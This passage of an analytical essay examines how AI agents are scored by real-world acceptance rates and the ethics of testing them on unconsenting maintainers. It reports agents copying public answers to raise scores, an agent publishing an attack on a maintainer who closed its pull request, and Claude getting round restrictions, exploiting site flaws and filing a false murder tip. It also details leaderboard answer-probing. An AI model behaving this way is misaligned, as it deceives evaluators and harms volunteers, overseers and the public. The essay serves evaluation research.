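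Upwork's Human+Agent Productivity Index, the source of the results VentureBeat reported, uses a narrow selection of jobs, which raises the score. Upwork openly states that it chose simple, well-defined jobs, nearly all priced under $500. Jobs like these account for less than 6% of the money clients spend on the marketplace. Freelancers had already completed all of them successfully, so the index also leaves out jobs that nobody could complete. Task selection can also lower a score, as when other AI tools removed many of curl's easier flaws before Claude Mythos searched the code.

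The operator's choice of tasks usually raises the score too. Projects merge agents' documentation changes more often than most other kinds of agent work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that, among 33,596 agent pull requests, the unmerged ones tended to change more lines and files. An operator could therefore raise an agent's merge rate by giving it small documentation changes. The choice of tasks lowers the score if people keep the easy work and give the agent problems they have failed to solve.

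The choice of which work to submit is often the hardest selection effect to see. Logicstar's *Agents in the Wild*, a dashboard that tracks pull requests on GitHub, reports that 93.4% of closed pull requests from Codex were merged, compared with 77.4% from Copilot and 80.3% from people. Codex opens a pull request only after a person has approved the work, while Copilot opens a draft without prior approval. Logicstar therefore warns against treating merge rates as a measure of agent quality. Codex also works mostly in projects that ten or fewer users have bookmarked, and agents' merge rates tend to be lower in more popular projects.

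A simple formula shows how much screening can do. If a share *q* of an agent's results is good, and the operator submits a share *h* of the good results and *k* of the bad ones, the share of good work among submissions is

*hq* / [*hq* + *k*(1 − *q*)]

If 40% of an agent's results are good, and its operator keeps 90% of the good results and 20% of the bad ones, the share of good results rises to 75%. This makes the agent look better, even though it delivers less because the operator has discarded a tenth of its good results.

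The security company AISLE (2026) says that it sent curl 29 findings in August and that 28 (97%) proved valid. Stenberg praised the findings and the "team of skilled humans" behind them. This rate is good evidence about AISLE's service as a whole, but the company doesn't say how many candidate findings its staff rejected, so the rate doesn't show how accurate the AI system is on its own.

Selective reporting raises scores even when all the systems are equally good. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by having people vote between their answers. The site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

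The highest of several measured acceptance rates tends to be an overestimate. If ten equally good agents each have a measured rate with a standard error of 3 points, and the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best result will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Reporters and critics who look for embarrassing failures introduce a bias in the opposite direction.

### A falling rate without a worse system

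The mix of people who submit work can also change an acceptance rate. Suppose careful reporters of security flaws are right 20% of the time and careless ones 1%. If a share *w* of reports comes from careful reporters, the confirmed rate is

*p* = 0.20*w* + 0.01(1 − *w*)

As *w* falls from 74% to 21%, the rate falls from 15% to 5%, although neither group has become less accurate and no AI system has become less able. The 15% and 5% rates are close to curl's before and during 2025, respectively.

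However, an influx of careless reports may not fully explain the decline in curl's confirmed rate. Suppose curl had received 100 reports, 74 of them careful, and careless reporters had then doubled the total to 200. The confirmed rate would have fallen to 8%. It would have fallen to 5% only if careless reports had raised the total to about 350. Stenberg says only that the volume more than doubled, so careful reporters may also have sent fewer reports or been right less often.

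curl's rate later recovered as AI use became nearly universal, so the important division was probably between careful and careless work, not between human and AI work. By October, according to Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, every recent report involved AI. An evaluator could separate a change in the mix from a change in ability by following the same reporters over time.

Changing the mix of agents can reverse a comparison of merge rates. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) covers 71,677 agent pull requests, some of which had a line in their commits naming a co-author. Projects merged 55.6% of the pull requests with that line and 77.5% of those without it. But Codex, which wrote half of the pull requests and had a high merge rate, almost never added the line. With Codex excluded, the merge rate was 23.7 percentage points higher for pull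 requests with the line.

That second figure is also a poor measure of what a co-author contributes. Much of the advantage came from Copilot, whose pull requests without a co-author line were mostly single-commit drafts. When the researchers compared only Copilot pull requests with several commits within the same repository, the advantage disappeared.

### Volume, easy targets and friendly deciders

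Gaming means raising a score without getting better at the work it is meant to measure. People have long done this, and AI agents may do it without being told to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in a security evaluation put great effort into learning how they were scored.

People gamed Hacktoberfest, a yearly event run by the cloud company DigitalOcean, in three ways. Participants earned a T-shirt by making four pull requests to open-source projects in October. In 2020, a popular YouTube video showed how to make trivial ones. According to *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest*, participants submitted many pull requests that added useless comments to code or made incorrect punctuation changes to documentation. Some people also created fake projects and approved their friends' pull requests.

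Sending many pull requests worked because people lost almost nothing when one was rejected, and at first a pull request could count without a maintainer accepting it. DigitalOcean later counted 621,104 pull requests in participating projects. Maintainers merged 166,057 of them (27%) and labelled 9,598 as spam or invalid. The 9,598 probably understates the spam, because labelling it took extra work. Another 17,260 pull requests went to projects that DigitalOcean had excluded for going against the event's values.

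Legitimate projects can resemble the fake ones, since users of coding agents often merge their own agents' work. Some changes are merged without any review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that merge some pull requests unreviewed, 69% of agents' test changes, 41% of their refactors and 25% of their bug fixes skipped review. For people, the rates were between 8% and 14%, depending on the type of change. The median project reviewed nearly everything, but an operator who wanted a high merge rate could still send tests to projects that often skip review.

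### Persuasive presentation

People who can't check a piece of work may rely on its description when deciding whether to accept it. Qi and colleagues cite a study by Xiao and colleagues of 18,256 pull requests with descriptions written by Copilot. The study found that maintainers merged these pull requests more often and reviewed them faster. Developers who use Copilot for descriptions may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the descriptions persuaded anyone.

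Persuasion is likely to work on claims about speed, since checking them takes effort. In one example from Qi and colleagues' data, Devin said it had cut a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. A maintainer merged the change 1.1 hours after it arrived, and nobody reported repeating the measurement. The claim may well have been true. But the researchers also tested rejected fixes that had been submitted with a measured improvement, and of the 23 they could run, only 6 delivered the improvement claimed. They ran each fix just three times, mostly on workloads that an agent had built, so this is a rough estimate.

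Polish doesn't always help a submission. Stenberg complains that AI-written security reports are far too long, even when the flaw is simple. But he welcomes the working demonstrations that now often come with them. These make a report more convincing because the person judging it can test it.

### Learning hidden answers from scores

In some contests, an entrant can work out the answers from the scores. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, did this in a Kaggle competition to classify 512 cervical scans into three categories. Kaggle scored entries by log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that an entry gave to each correct answer. An entrant can choose probabilities so that every possible set of answers produces a different score.

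Suppose there are two images, each either A or B. An entrant gives the first a 90% chance of being A and the second a 60% chance:

| True answers | Log loss |
|---|---|
| A, A | 0.308 |
| A, B | 0.511 |
| B, A | 1.407 |
| B, B | 1.609 |

If the reported score is 0.511, the first image must be A and the second B. In a larger test, Whitehill gave every class equal probability for the images he wasn't yet probing, then subtracted their known contribution from the score. He learned four answers at a time, and later six.

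Kaggle allowed five submissions a day. After 98 rounds, Whitehill had all 512 answers and a perfect score, which put him fourth of 848 without training a model. Kaggle based the final ranking on a larger set of images, and he fell to 225th because he had given every class equal probability for the other 75%. He still finished ahead of more than 600 entrants, so even a partial leak can raise an entrant's ranking substantially.

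Honest entrants can also fit their work to a public score without meaning to. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes its author's record from a Kaggle contest. A shared model had the best public score in that record, 0.856, but scored only 0.832 on the private data. The author's best private result, 0.860, had a public score of 0.844.

The private data also becomes less useful if organisers keep reusing it. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning contest, had given out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Each score reveals a little about the tasks, even if nobody sees them.

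Leaks can let competitors bypass the public score. A software fault at Kaggle exposed private scores for about a year. *Kaggle fixes vulnerability that disclosed private leaderboard data via API* (2020) quotes the company as identifying one person it believed had benefited.

AI agents take similar shortcuts, and not only when they can see MLE-bench's test scores. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an experiment in which users repeatedly pressed agents to raise their score on a public file that contained the answers. Across 34 tasks and 13 agents, the researchers found 403 runs in which an agent raised that score through a shortcut, usually copying the answers or training on them, without doing better on hidden data. Stronger models did this more often. Telling the agents not to use the public answers mostly stopped it.

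### Undisclosed human help

Human help can raise an AI's score at any point, and concealed help is hard to document because it may leave no trace. The available evidence mostly shows how much opportunity people have to help. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects merged 83.8% of a sample of Claude Code pull requests, but only 54.9% of the merged ones had a single commit. Projects therefore merged about 46% of the sample with no recorded revision. The agent or a person could have made the later revisions, and human pull requests needed revision about as often.

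Commit names don't reliably show who did the work. Yu and colleagues found that 80.6% of pull requests with at least one apparently human author and committer were merged, compared with 41.3% of those with only bots. But some agents use human-looking names, and nobody has checked how well the names reflect human effort. The gap may be due more to which agents use such names than to any human help they received.

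Even disclosed human help, like that of XBOW's reviewers, is hard to interpret without a record of what people rejected or changed. Readers may not be able to tell whether a person helped with a difficult step or only approved the finished result.

### Whether real outcomes are harder to game than graders

Someone with money or code at stake is most likely to be harder to fool than a grader when they both discover the error and suffer the consequences. PetFinder.my, a pet adoption site, held a Kaggle contest and then tried to use the winning solutions on its website. Vice reports that Benjamin Minixhofer, who had placed sixth and volunteered to help, found hidden test answers in one leading team's code. The team had used only some of the answers, to keep its score realistic. The organisers disqualified the team, but by then the false result had stood as a real outcome for nine months after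 the contest closed.

Having a stake in the outcome helps much less if the harm appears after the decision. For example, some of the merged performance fixes that Qi and colleagues tested didn't work, and the maintainers had apparently not noticed. If someone chooses work by how likely it is to be merged, faults that surface later don't affect the choice.

Payment or acceptance is also a weaker check when someone other than the person paying for or accepting the work bears the harm. At Hacktoberfest, DigitalOcean paid for the shirts, but maintainers had to deal with the spam. Angry maintainers eventually damaged DigitalOcean's reputation, and the company then changed the rules within days. A maintainer who merges a security flaw may likewise lose little compared with the users whose data it exposes.

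Live venues have two other advantages over a fixed grader. A developer can query an automated grader thousands of times in private, while a maintainer answers slowly and may stop answering someone who becomes a nuisance. People can also change their rules when they notice a trick, as curl and DigitalOcean did, whereas a fixed grader keeps rewarding it. Neither advantage is reliable, because gaming can take few queries (Whitehill needed fewer than 100) and each rule change makes earlier acceptance rates less comparable with later ones.

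### Remedies

Evaluators can limit selective reporting by registering attempts in advance. The register should list the version of the AI system, the rule for choosing tasks, the number of attempts, the human help allowed and the date when counting stops. For security flaws, they can publish a hash of each entry, as Anthropic does with its findings, and reveal the details later. But a company could rehearse privately and register only the tasks its agent had already done well. To prevent this, an independent organisation could choose the tasks and run the agent.

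Publishing every submission lets other people check the count and the standard used to reach it. For example, curl's team put all of Anthropic's November reports on GitHub, so anyone can check why it classed so few as vulnerabilities. But publication doesn't reveal attempts the operator discarded. It can also exaggerate the number of independent successes, since entrants can repackage one shared solution as many different ones.

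Deposits make careless submissions expensive. Suppose a programme pays $1,000 for a confirmed flaw and requires an $11 deposit, which it keeps if the report fails. A reporter who is right 1% of the time would lose about $0.89 per report on average, while one who is right 20% of the time would gain about $191. HackerOne's reputation points work similarly. A resolved report earns 7 points and an invalid one loses 5, so someone whose reports all end in one of these two ways must be right more than 41.7% of the time to gain any. But people can abandon an account with a bad record, and a programme that keeps deposits has a reason to reject good reports. Keeping the deposit only when a report is plainly baseless would be safer.

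Submission limits mainly slow gaming down. At five submissions a day, Whitehill's 98 rounds would take 20 days. Scoring the final entries on data that has never produced a public score is a much stronger defence. Hacktoberfest instead limited the event to projects that had opted in, and counted a pull request only if a maintainer merged or explicitly accepted it. The organisers, who have an interest in presenting the reform as a success, say that maintainers reported better contributions in 2021, when participation was lower. Requiring acceptance did at least remove the reward for pull requests that maintainers ignored.

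Comparing AI work with matched human work can remove some differences in the tasks and in who judges them. Farrag cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which projects merged Claude Code's pull requests less often than human-written ones submitted by the same developers to the same projects. This rules out differences between accounts as the cause, but the developers may have given Claude different kinds of work than they did themselves.

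A better design would list the tasks first and randomly assign each one to the agent or a person. Both would follow the same rules for help and screening, and the evaluator would count every assigned task, including those that never led to a submission. Medical researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis and use it so that excluding dropouts doesn't make a treatment look more effective than it is. This design would measure how often each side delivers accepted work from the whole list, but it would not make the list representative of other work.

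Later outcomes such as reverts and follow-up fixes can reveal faults missed by whoever accepted the work, but the findings depend on what the evaluator tracks. *What 33,000 Agentic Pull Requests Reveal* (2026) cites research by Pham and Ghaleb, who found that named parts of a program, such as functions, lasted a median of 3 days when agents introduced them and 34 days when people did. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tracked individual lines and found that agents' code lasted slightly longer than people's. People may also use agents for more experimental work, which they expect to rewrite soon.

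An agent could also game these measures by adding code that nobody uses and therefore nobody fixes. Reverts and confirmed faults are harder to avoid in code that people run every day, so an evaluator should record how much people use the code. The evaluator should also follow human and agent changes for the same length of time.

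## The ethics of testing AI on people who have not agreed to it

Most remedies for selection and gaming require more live submissions, and a person has to judge nearly all of them. The maintainer who reads the code or the client who pays for it may not know that an evaluator is running a test.

### Who bears the cost

Reviewers lose time checking AI submissions, and clients may pay for faulty work. An AI system that wins one of a contest's ten prizes leaves nine for people, unless the organisers let it compete outside the ranking. When a project merges AI-written code, its users are exposed to any fault the reviewers miss, and a maintainer who agrees to the test can't agree on their behalf.

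AI-generated contributions may also harm other contributors. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, who estimated that as these contributions spread, the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Some of those contributors probably submitted careless AI work themselves, so the figure doesn't show how much honest newcomers were harmed.

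Nobody seems to have measured how much work a large live test creates for volunteers, but we can estimate it roughly. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 pull requests, maintainers merge 400, and 4.5% of the merged changes later need repair. The 4.5% is the rate that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found for agents, and the other numbers in the table are assumptions.

| What happens | Pull requests | Volunteer time for each | Total |
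|---|---|---|---|
| Closed or ignored after a quick look | 300 | 5 minutes | 25 hours |
| Reviewed once | 500 | 30 minutes | 250 hours |
| Reviewed over several rounds | 200 | 90 minutes | 300 hours |
| Merged and later repaired | 18 of the above | 2 hours | 36 hours |

The total is 611 hours, or about 15 working weeks. At $75 an hour, that is roughly $46,000 of unpaid labour. If the model fees were $5 per change, the evaluator would spend $5,000, about a ninth as much. The estimate depends heavily on review time, since the reviews would take 83 hours at five minutes per pull request and 1,000 hours at an hour each.

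Comparing two systems takes more of volunteers' time. In the earlier example with realistic reviewer errors, telling a system whose work is good 60% of the time from one at 70% took about 1,160 submissions from each. On the assumptions above, volunteers would spend about 1,400 hours on them. The time each project loses also depends on how the evaluator spreads the work. It would be 37 minutes each for a thousand projects, or 31 hours each for 20.

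### Deliberately flawed patches for Linux

In August 2020, researchers from the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to see whether reviewers would catch them. A timeline from the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board lists five messages in under three weeks, all sent under false identities (Cook (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*).

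Four outside researchers complained to the conference that was due to publish the resulting paper, according to a comment by one of them under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). In April 2021, the university's researchers sent another set of patches, which seem to have been honest but poor. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, no longer trusted the source and banned the whole university from contributing.

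The board then had to check everything the university had contributed. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that the board re-reviewed 435 changes and found 349 correct and 39 in need of fixing. Later changes had already repaired another 25, and the remaining 22 needed no verdict. The board thanked 85 developers for helping. If each change took half an hour, the re-review would have taken about 218 hours, far longer than reading the five messages. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the deliberately flawed code reached the main kernel.

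The researchers withdrew the paper. In an apology quoted in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*, they admitted wasting the community's effort "without its knowledge or permission". The board asked the university to review its patches internally and find an experienced developer to advise it. Cook wrote that until the university did so, its patches would "continue to find a chilly reception".

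The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines*, which date from this affair, allow anyone to study public code and messages. They say developers have consented to receive good-faith patches, but not deliberately flawed ones, and that research on developers' behaviour needs their explicit agreement and full disclosure.

AI evaluations don't fit neatly under any one of these rules. A genuine AI-written fix is a good-faith patch, but an evaluator who sends several hundred such fixes to record how developers respond is also running an experiment on those developers.

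### AI comments on Reddit

From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that posed as ordinary users. Some of these accounts claimed personal experience, including one that claimed to belong to a survivor of sexual assault. To tailor the arguments, the researchers also had an AI model infer details such as a user's age, gender and politics from past posts.

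The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI content. Its moderators learned of the study only when the researchers told them afterwards. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to stop publication. The researchers replied that the test could be realistic only if people did not know about it, and that they had read every comment for harmful content before posting it. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher and promised stricter review. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

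A university ethics committee reviewed the study beforehand and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. Committee review is therefore a poor substitute for asking participants for their consent, even when the committee identifies the right problem.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of "gatekeeping". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post. The agent later published an apology.

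In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, partly to limit the burden on volunteers. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and writing it up and measuring the possible gain had taken him longer than making the change would have. About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually from people who had read its post rather than his. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth merging from anyone.

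The agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator said that the agent had very little supervision and that nobody had told it to attack Shambaugh. When the agent reported comments on its pull requests, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

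Shambaugh sees a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. These are his own estimates, and nobody can verify the operator's account. In all three cases, a volunteer who had declined a contribution had to defend his reputation against somebody he couldn't identify. He also had no institution to complain to, whereas developers could complain to the Minnesota researchers' university.

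### Claude on real websites

A test can reach outsiders even when the evaluator doesn't intend it to. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages for Anthropic. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the form for tips, writing that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched a description.

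Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

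Anthropic disclosed the tip in an October report on unintended actions by Claude. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Claude had also exploited basic software flaws to run commands and bypassed limits on access to public data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies.

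Anthropic says that these cases had minimal real-world impact. The false tip did little harm because the police system marked it as spam and investigators never received it. Officials didn't explain why the system marked it as spam, and nothing suggests that Anthropic's precautions were the reason. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic stopped the automated testing process after discovering the tip. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations. The White House responded by requiring AI companies to notify affected parties of such incidents.

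An evaluator's list of forbidden actions will probably have gaps. A list of permitted sites and actions is safer, because the agent then needs approval for anything the evaluator overlooked.

### When reviewers count as research subjects

In the United States, the Common Rule regulates federally funded research on people. Broadly, a person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them by interacting with them, in a study meant to produce general knowledge. An evaluator who sends a pull request and records the reply is interacting with the reviewer, but it is less clear whether the information is about the reviewer or only about the code.

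A study that tests whether reviewers notice planted flaws or mark down AI work is a study of the reviewers. One that counts merges to score an AI system is mainly about the system, but it also measures people if the evaluator estimates reviewers' error rates to correct the merge rate.

Informed people disagreed about whether the rules for human-subjects research should apply to the Minnesota study. A kernel developer commented on LWN that the university maintained its study was not human-subjects research. Another reader thought it absurd to apply rules written for medical experiments to a few bad patches, and noted that shops change prices to see how customers react. One of the researchers who had complained replied that harm need not be physical, and that wasting people's time without their consent was enough. A further comment cited two reports that stress informed consent: the Belmont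 Report of 1979, on which the Common Rule is based, and the Menlo Report of 2012, which adapts Belmont's principles to computing.

An ethics board can waive consent if a study carries minimal risk, doesn't harm participants' rights and would be impracticable without the waiver. Researchers should tell participants about the study afterwards where appropriate. A study that submits a few useful, openly labelled pull requests might qualify, but one that puts hidden flaws in software used by millions of people almost certainly wouldn't.

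The Common Rule generally doesn't cover tests that a company funds itself, so an AI company may be able to run the same test without asking an ethics board, even though it takes just as much of the reviewer's time.

Getting consent from everyone involved in a project is often impractical. *Motivation, Design, and Ubiquity* (2007) points out that a project may have thousands of contributors, and that a researcher can't know in advance whose code a study will examine. These difficulties are a strong reason not to require consent for studies of old code, but they matter much less for live tests, which need agreement only from the people who will review the submissions.

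Asking developers first also seems to work. *Teaching Mining Software Repositories* (2025) cites research by Feitelson in which open-source developers were largely open to research if it was transparent. The study in *Individual context-free online community health indicators fail to identify open source software* (2023) began after the Minnesota affair, and the researchers explained their plans to the projects they studied. Some participants thought this was more cautious than necessary because their projects were already open. But the researchers only observed the projects and sent them nothing to review.

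### What reviewers ask of AI contributions

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* is the best evidence on what reviewers want. Of its 239 respondents, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Careless AI work from newcomers was at least a minor problem for 60.7% and a major one for 25.9%.

Only 12.6% of respondents would close a suspected drive-by contribution from a newcomer because it looked like unmodified AI output, while 55.6% would first ask the contributor to show that they understood it. Before reviewing AI work, 66.5% wanted it to pass automated tests, 56.9% wanted a clear description and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. About a fifth applied the same criteria to everyone.

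One respondent wrote that a change that saves its author ten minutes but takes the reviewer an hour "feels unfair and unsustainable". Of the 128 respondents who gave usable answers about unequal effort, 43% described contributors shifting work or frustration onto them, and 57% said they put more effort into a review when the contributor had visibly made an effort too.

These answers concern AI contributions in general, and the survey had no questions about evaluations. There was also no way to draw a representative sample. Some respondents review code as part of a paid job, and volunteers might be less patient.

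*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects they examined. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. An agent that submitted code without human involvement would therefore break many of the policies that allow AI, even if its code were excellent. The researchers found no policy for the other 882 projects, so an evaluator would have to ask their maintainers.

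Pressure for stricter rules is growing. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* found that maintainers in the projects it searched flagged as AI slop 13 pull requests opened in September 2025 and 335 opened in July 2026. Part of this rise may be because maintainers now label such work more readily. Codeberg, a code-hosting site, has banned contributions generated by language models, and GitHub has announced new ways for projects to limit outside contributions.

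### The case for testing without notice, and the case against

Defenders of unannounced tests can point out that open-source projects and bug bounty programmes publicly invite submissions. Contributors don't have to explain their motives, and people already send pull requests to learn, to impress employers or to earn a promotional T-shirt. If the code is honest and useful, measuring an AI system seems no worse a motive than these.

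A project's invitation to contribute has conditions, even if they are unwritten. Maintainers expect someone to answer questions, respond to criticism and take responsibility for mistakes. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun had told it to do this alone. If an evaluator assigns a named person to every submission, the objection that maintainers did not agree to the test is much weaker in projects that allow AI. The objection still applies to large tests, because maintainers who invite contributions have hardly agreed to judge several hundred submissions without pay.

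A second defence is that useful work benefits the projects that receive it. In the estimate above, volunteers spend 611 hours and receive 400 merged changes, so they save time overall if each change saves them more than about an hour and a half on average. Some fixes would save much more than that. But a project that rejects everything it receives spends time and gains nothing, even if volunteers as a whole benefit. The matplotlib task was also worth more to the project as practice for a beginner than as a way to make a chart faster, so even a correct solution from an agent would have taken an opportunity that Shambaugh had prepared for somebody else.

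Using up maintainers' scarce review time is a serious objection, but it applies to some tests more than others. A maintainer who wants help with a backlog may welcome 20 good fixes. But the evaluator can't know this without asking, and has an interest in assuming the maintainer would agree.

The best argument for secrecy is that reviewers who know they are in a test may read more carefully, or more generously, than usual. But this justifies withholding much less than its defenders suppose, because reviewers can agree to a test in advance without learning which submissions belong to it.

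Opponents also object that the benefits go to the tester, who gets a score that may help sell a product. Companies already profit from open-source code without paying for it, and maintainers may benefit from published evidence about which AI tools to trust, but neither point explains why volunteers should grade a company's product for free. If $46,000 is too much for an AI company to pay for a test, it is hard to argue that the test is worth that much of other people's time.

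### Designs that ask first

Evaluators can combine most of the following measures. Disclosure, caps and payment do not amount to consent on their own.

| Design | Who has agreed | What it costs in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Paid maintainers review private copies | Every reviewer | The code never enters the project, so reviewers have no stake in it |
| Organisers approve a contest entry | The organisers, and the entrants if they know beforehand | Rivals may change tactics, and the AI may skip the qualifying rounds |
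| Projects opt in | The maintainers who will review | Projects that welcome AI may accept more of its work |
| A person checks work before submission | Only the checker | The result measures the person and the AI together |
| The submission discloses AI authorship | Nobody, but reviewers can decline | Some reviewers judge labelled work differently |
| The evaluator caps submissions | Nobody | Little, unless the test concerns high volumes |
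| The evaluator pays for review time | Nobody, unless payment is part of an agreement | Paid reviewers may be more patient than unpaid ones |

Opting in probably distorts the results more than anything else in the table. Qi and colleagues found that some projects merge far more agent work than others. If only those projects volunteered, evaluators could learn little about the rest from the acceptance rate. Evaluators could reduce the problem by inviting a random sample of projects, reporting how many declined, and comparing the past merge rates of those that accepted and those that declined.

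Caps on pull requests per project, by contrast, can improve a test, because results from the same project tend to be similar. With the earlier estimate for agents (an intraclass correlation of 0.2), an evaluator would need 980 pull requests at ten per project to get as much information as 350 independent results, but only 420 at two per project. On the assumptions above, volunteers would spend about 257 hours instead of 599. The evaluator would need agreement from 210 projects instead of 98, which moves work from the volunteers to the evaluator.

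Human checking saves volunteers time in a similar way. At the screening rates in the earlier example, a checker would pass on 480 of every 1,000 results, so maintainers would have less than half as much to review. To measure the agent without the checker's help, the evaluator could pay maintainers to review a random sample of the 520 discarded results on private copies.

Reviewers should be paid for their time regardless of their verdict, since a bonus for merging would inflate the score by rewarding them for accepting code. Some volunteers may not want money, or may be unable to accept it from an AI company. The company could donate to the project instead, but the donation might not reach the person who did the reviewing.

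When a test depends on reviewers not knowing about it, the closest consensual substitute is to get agreement in advance. A project might agree to receive up to 20 unlabeled AI-written changes over six months, mixed in with ordinary contributions. Employers send fake phishing emails on a similar basis, as a commenter on LWN noted. Someone senior approves the exercise, and staff have usually accepted terms that allow it. Under the kernel's guidelines, every developer who might review the changes would have to agree, and a leader's approval would not be enough.

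Such a test would still make reviewers somewhat more alert, and the project would have to suspend any disclosure rule while it ran. A trusted person who reviews none of the changes should hold the list of AI submissions and be able to stop the test. Before each release, that person should have someone check any merged AI code again, because the software's users never agreed to take part. A named member of the evaluator's staff should also remain available to repair the code after the last result is recorded. This would meet the condition that 41.8% of the survey's respondents set for reviewing AI work at all.
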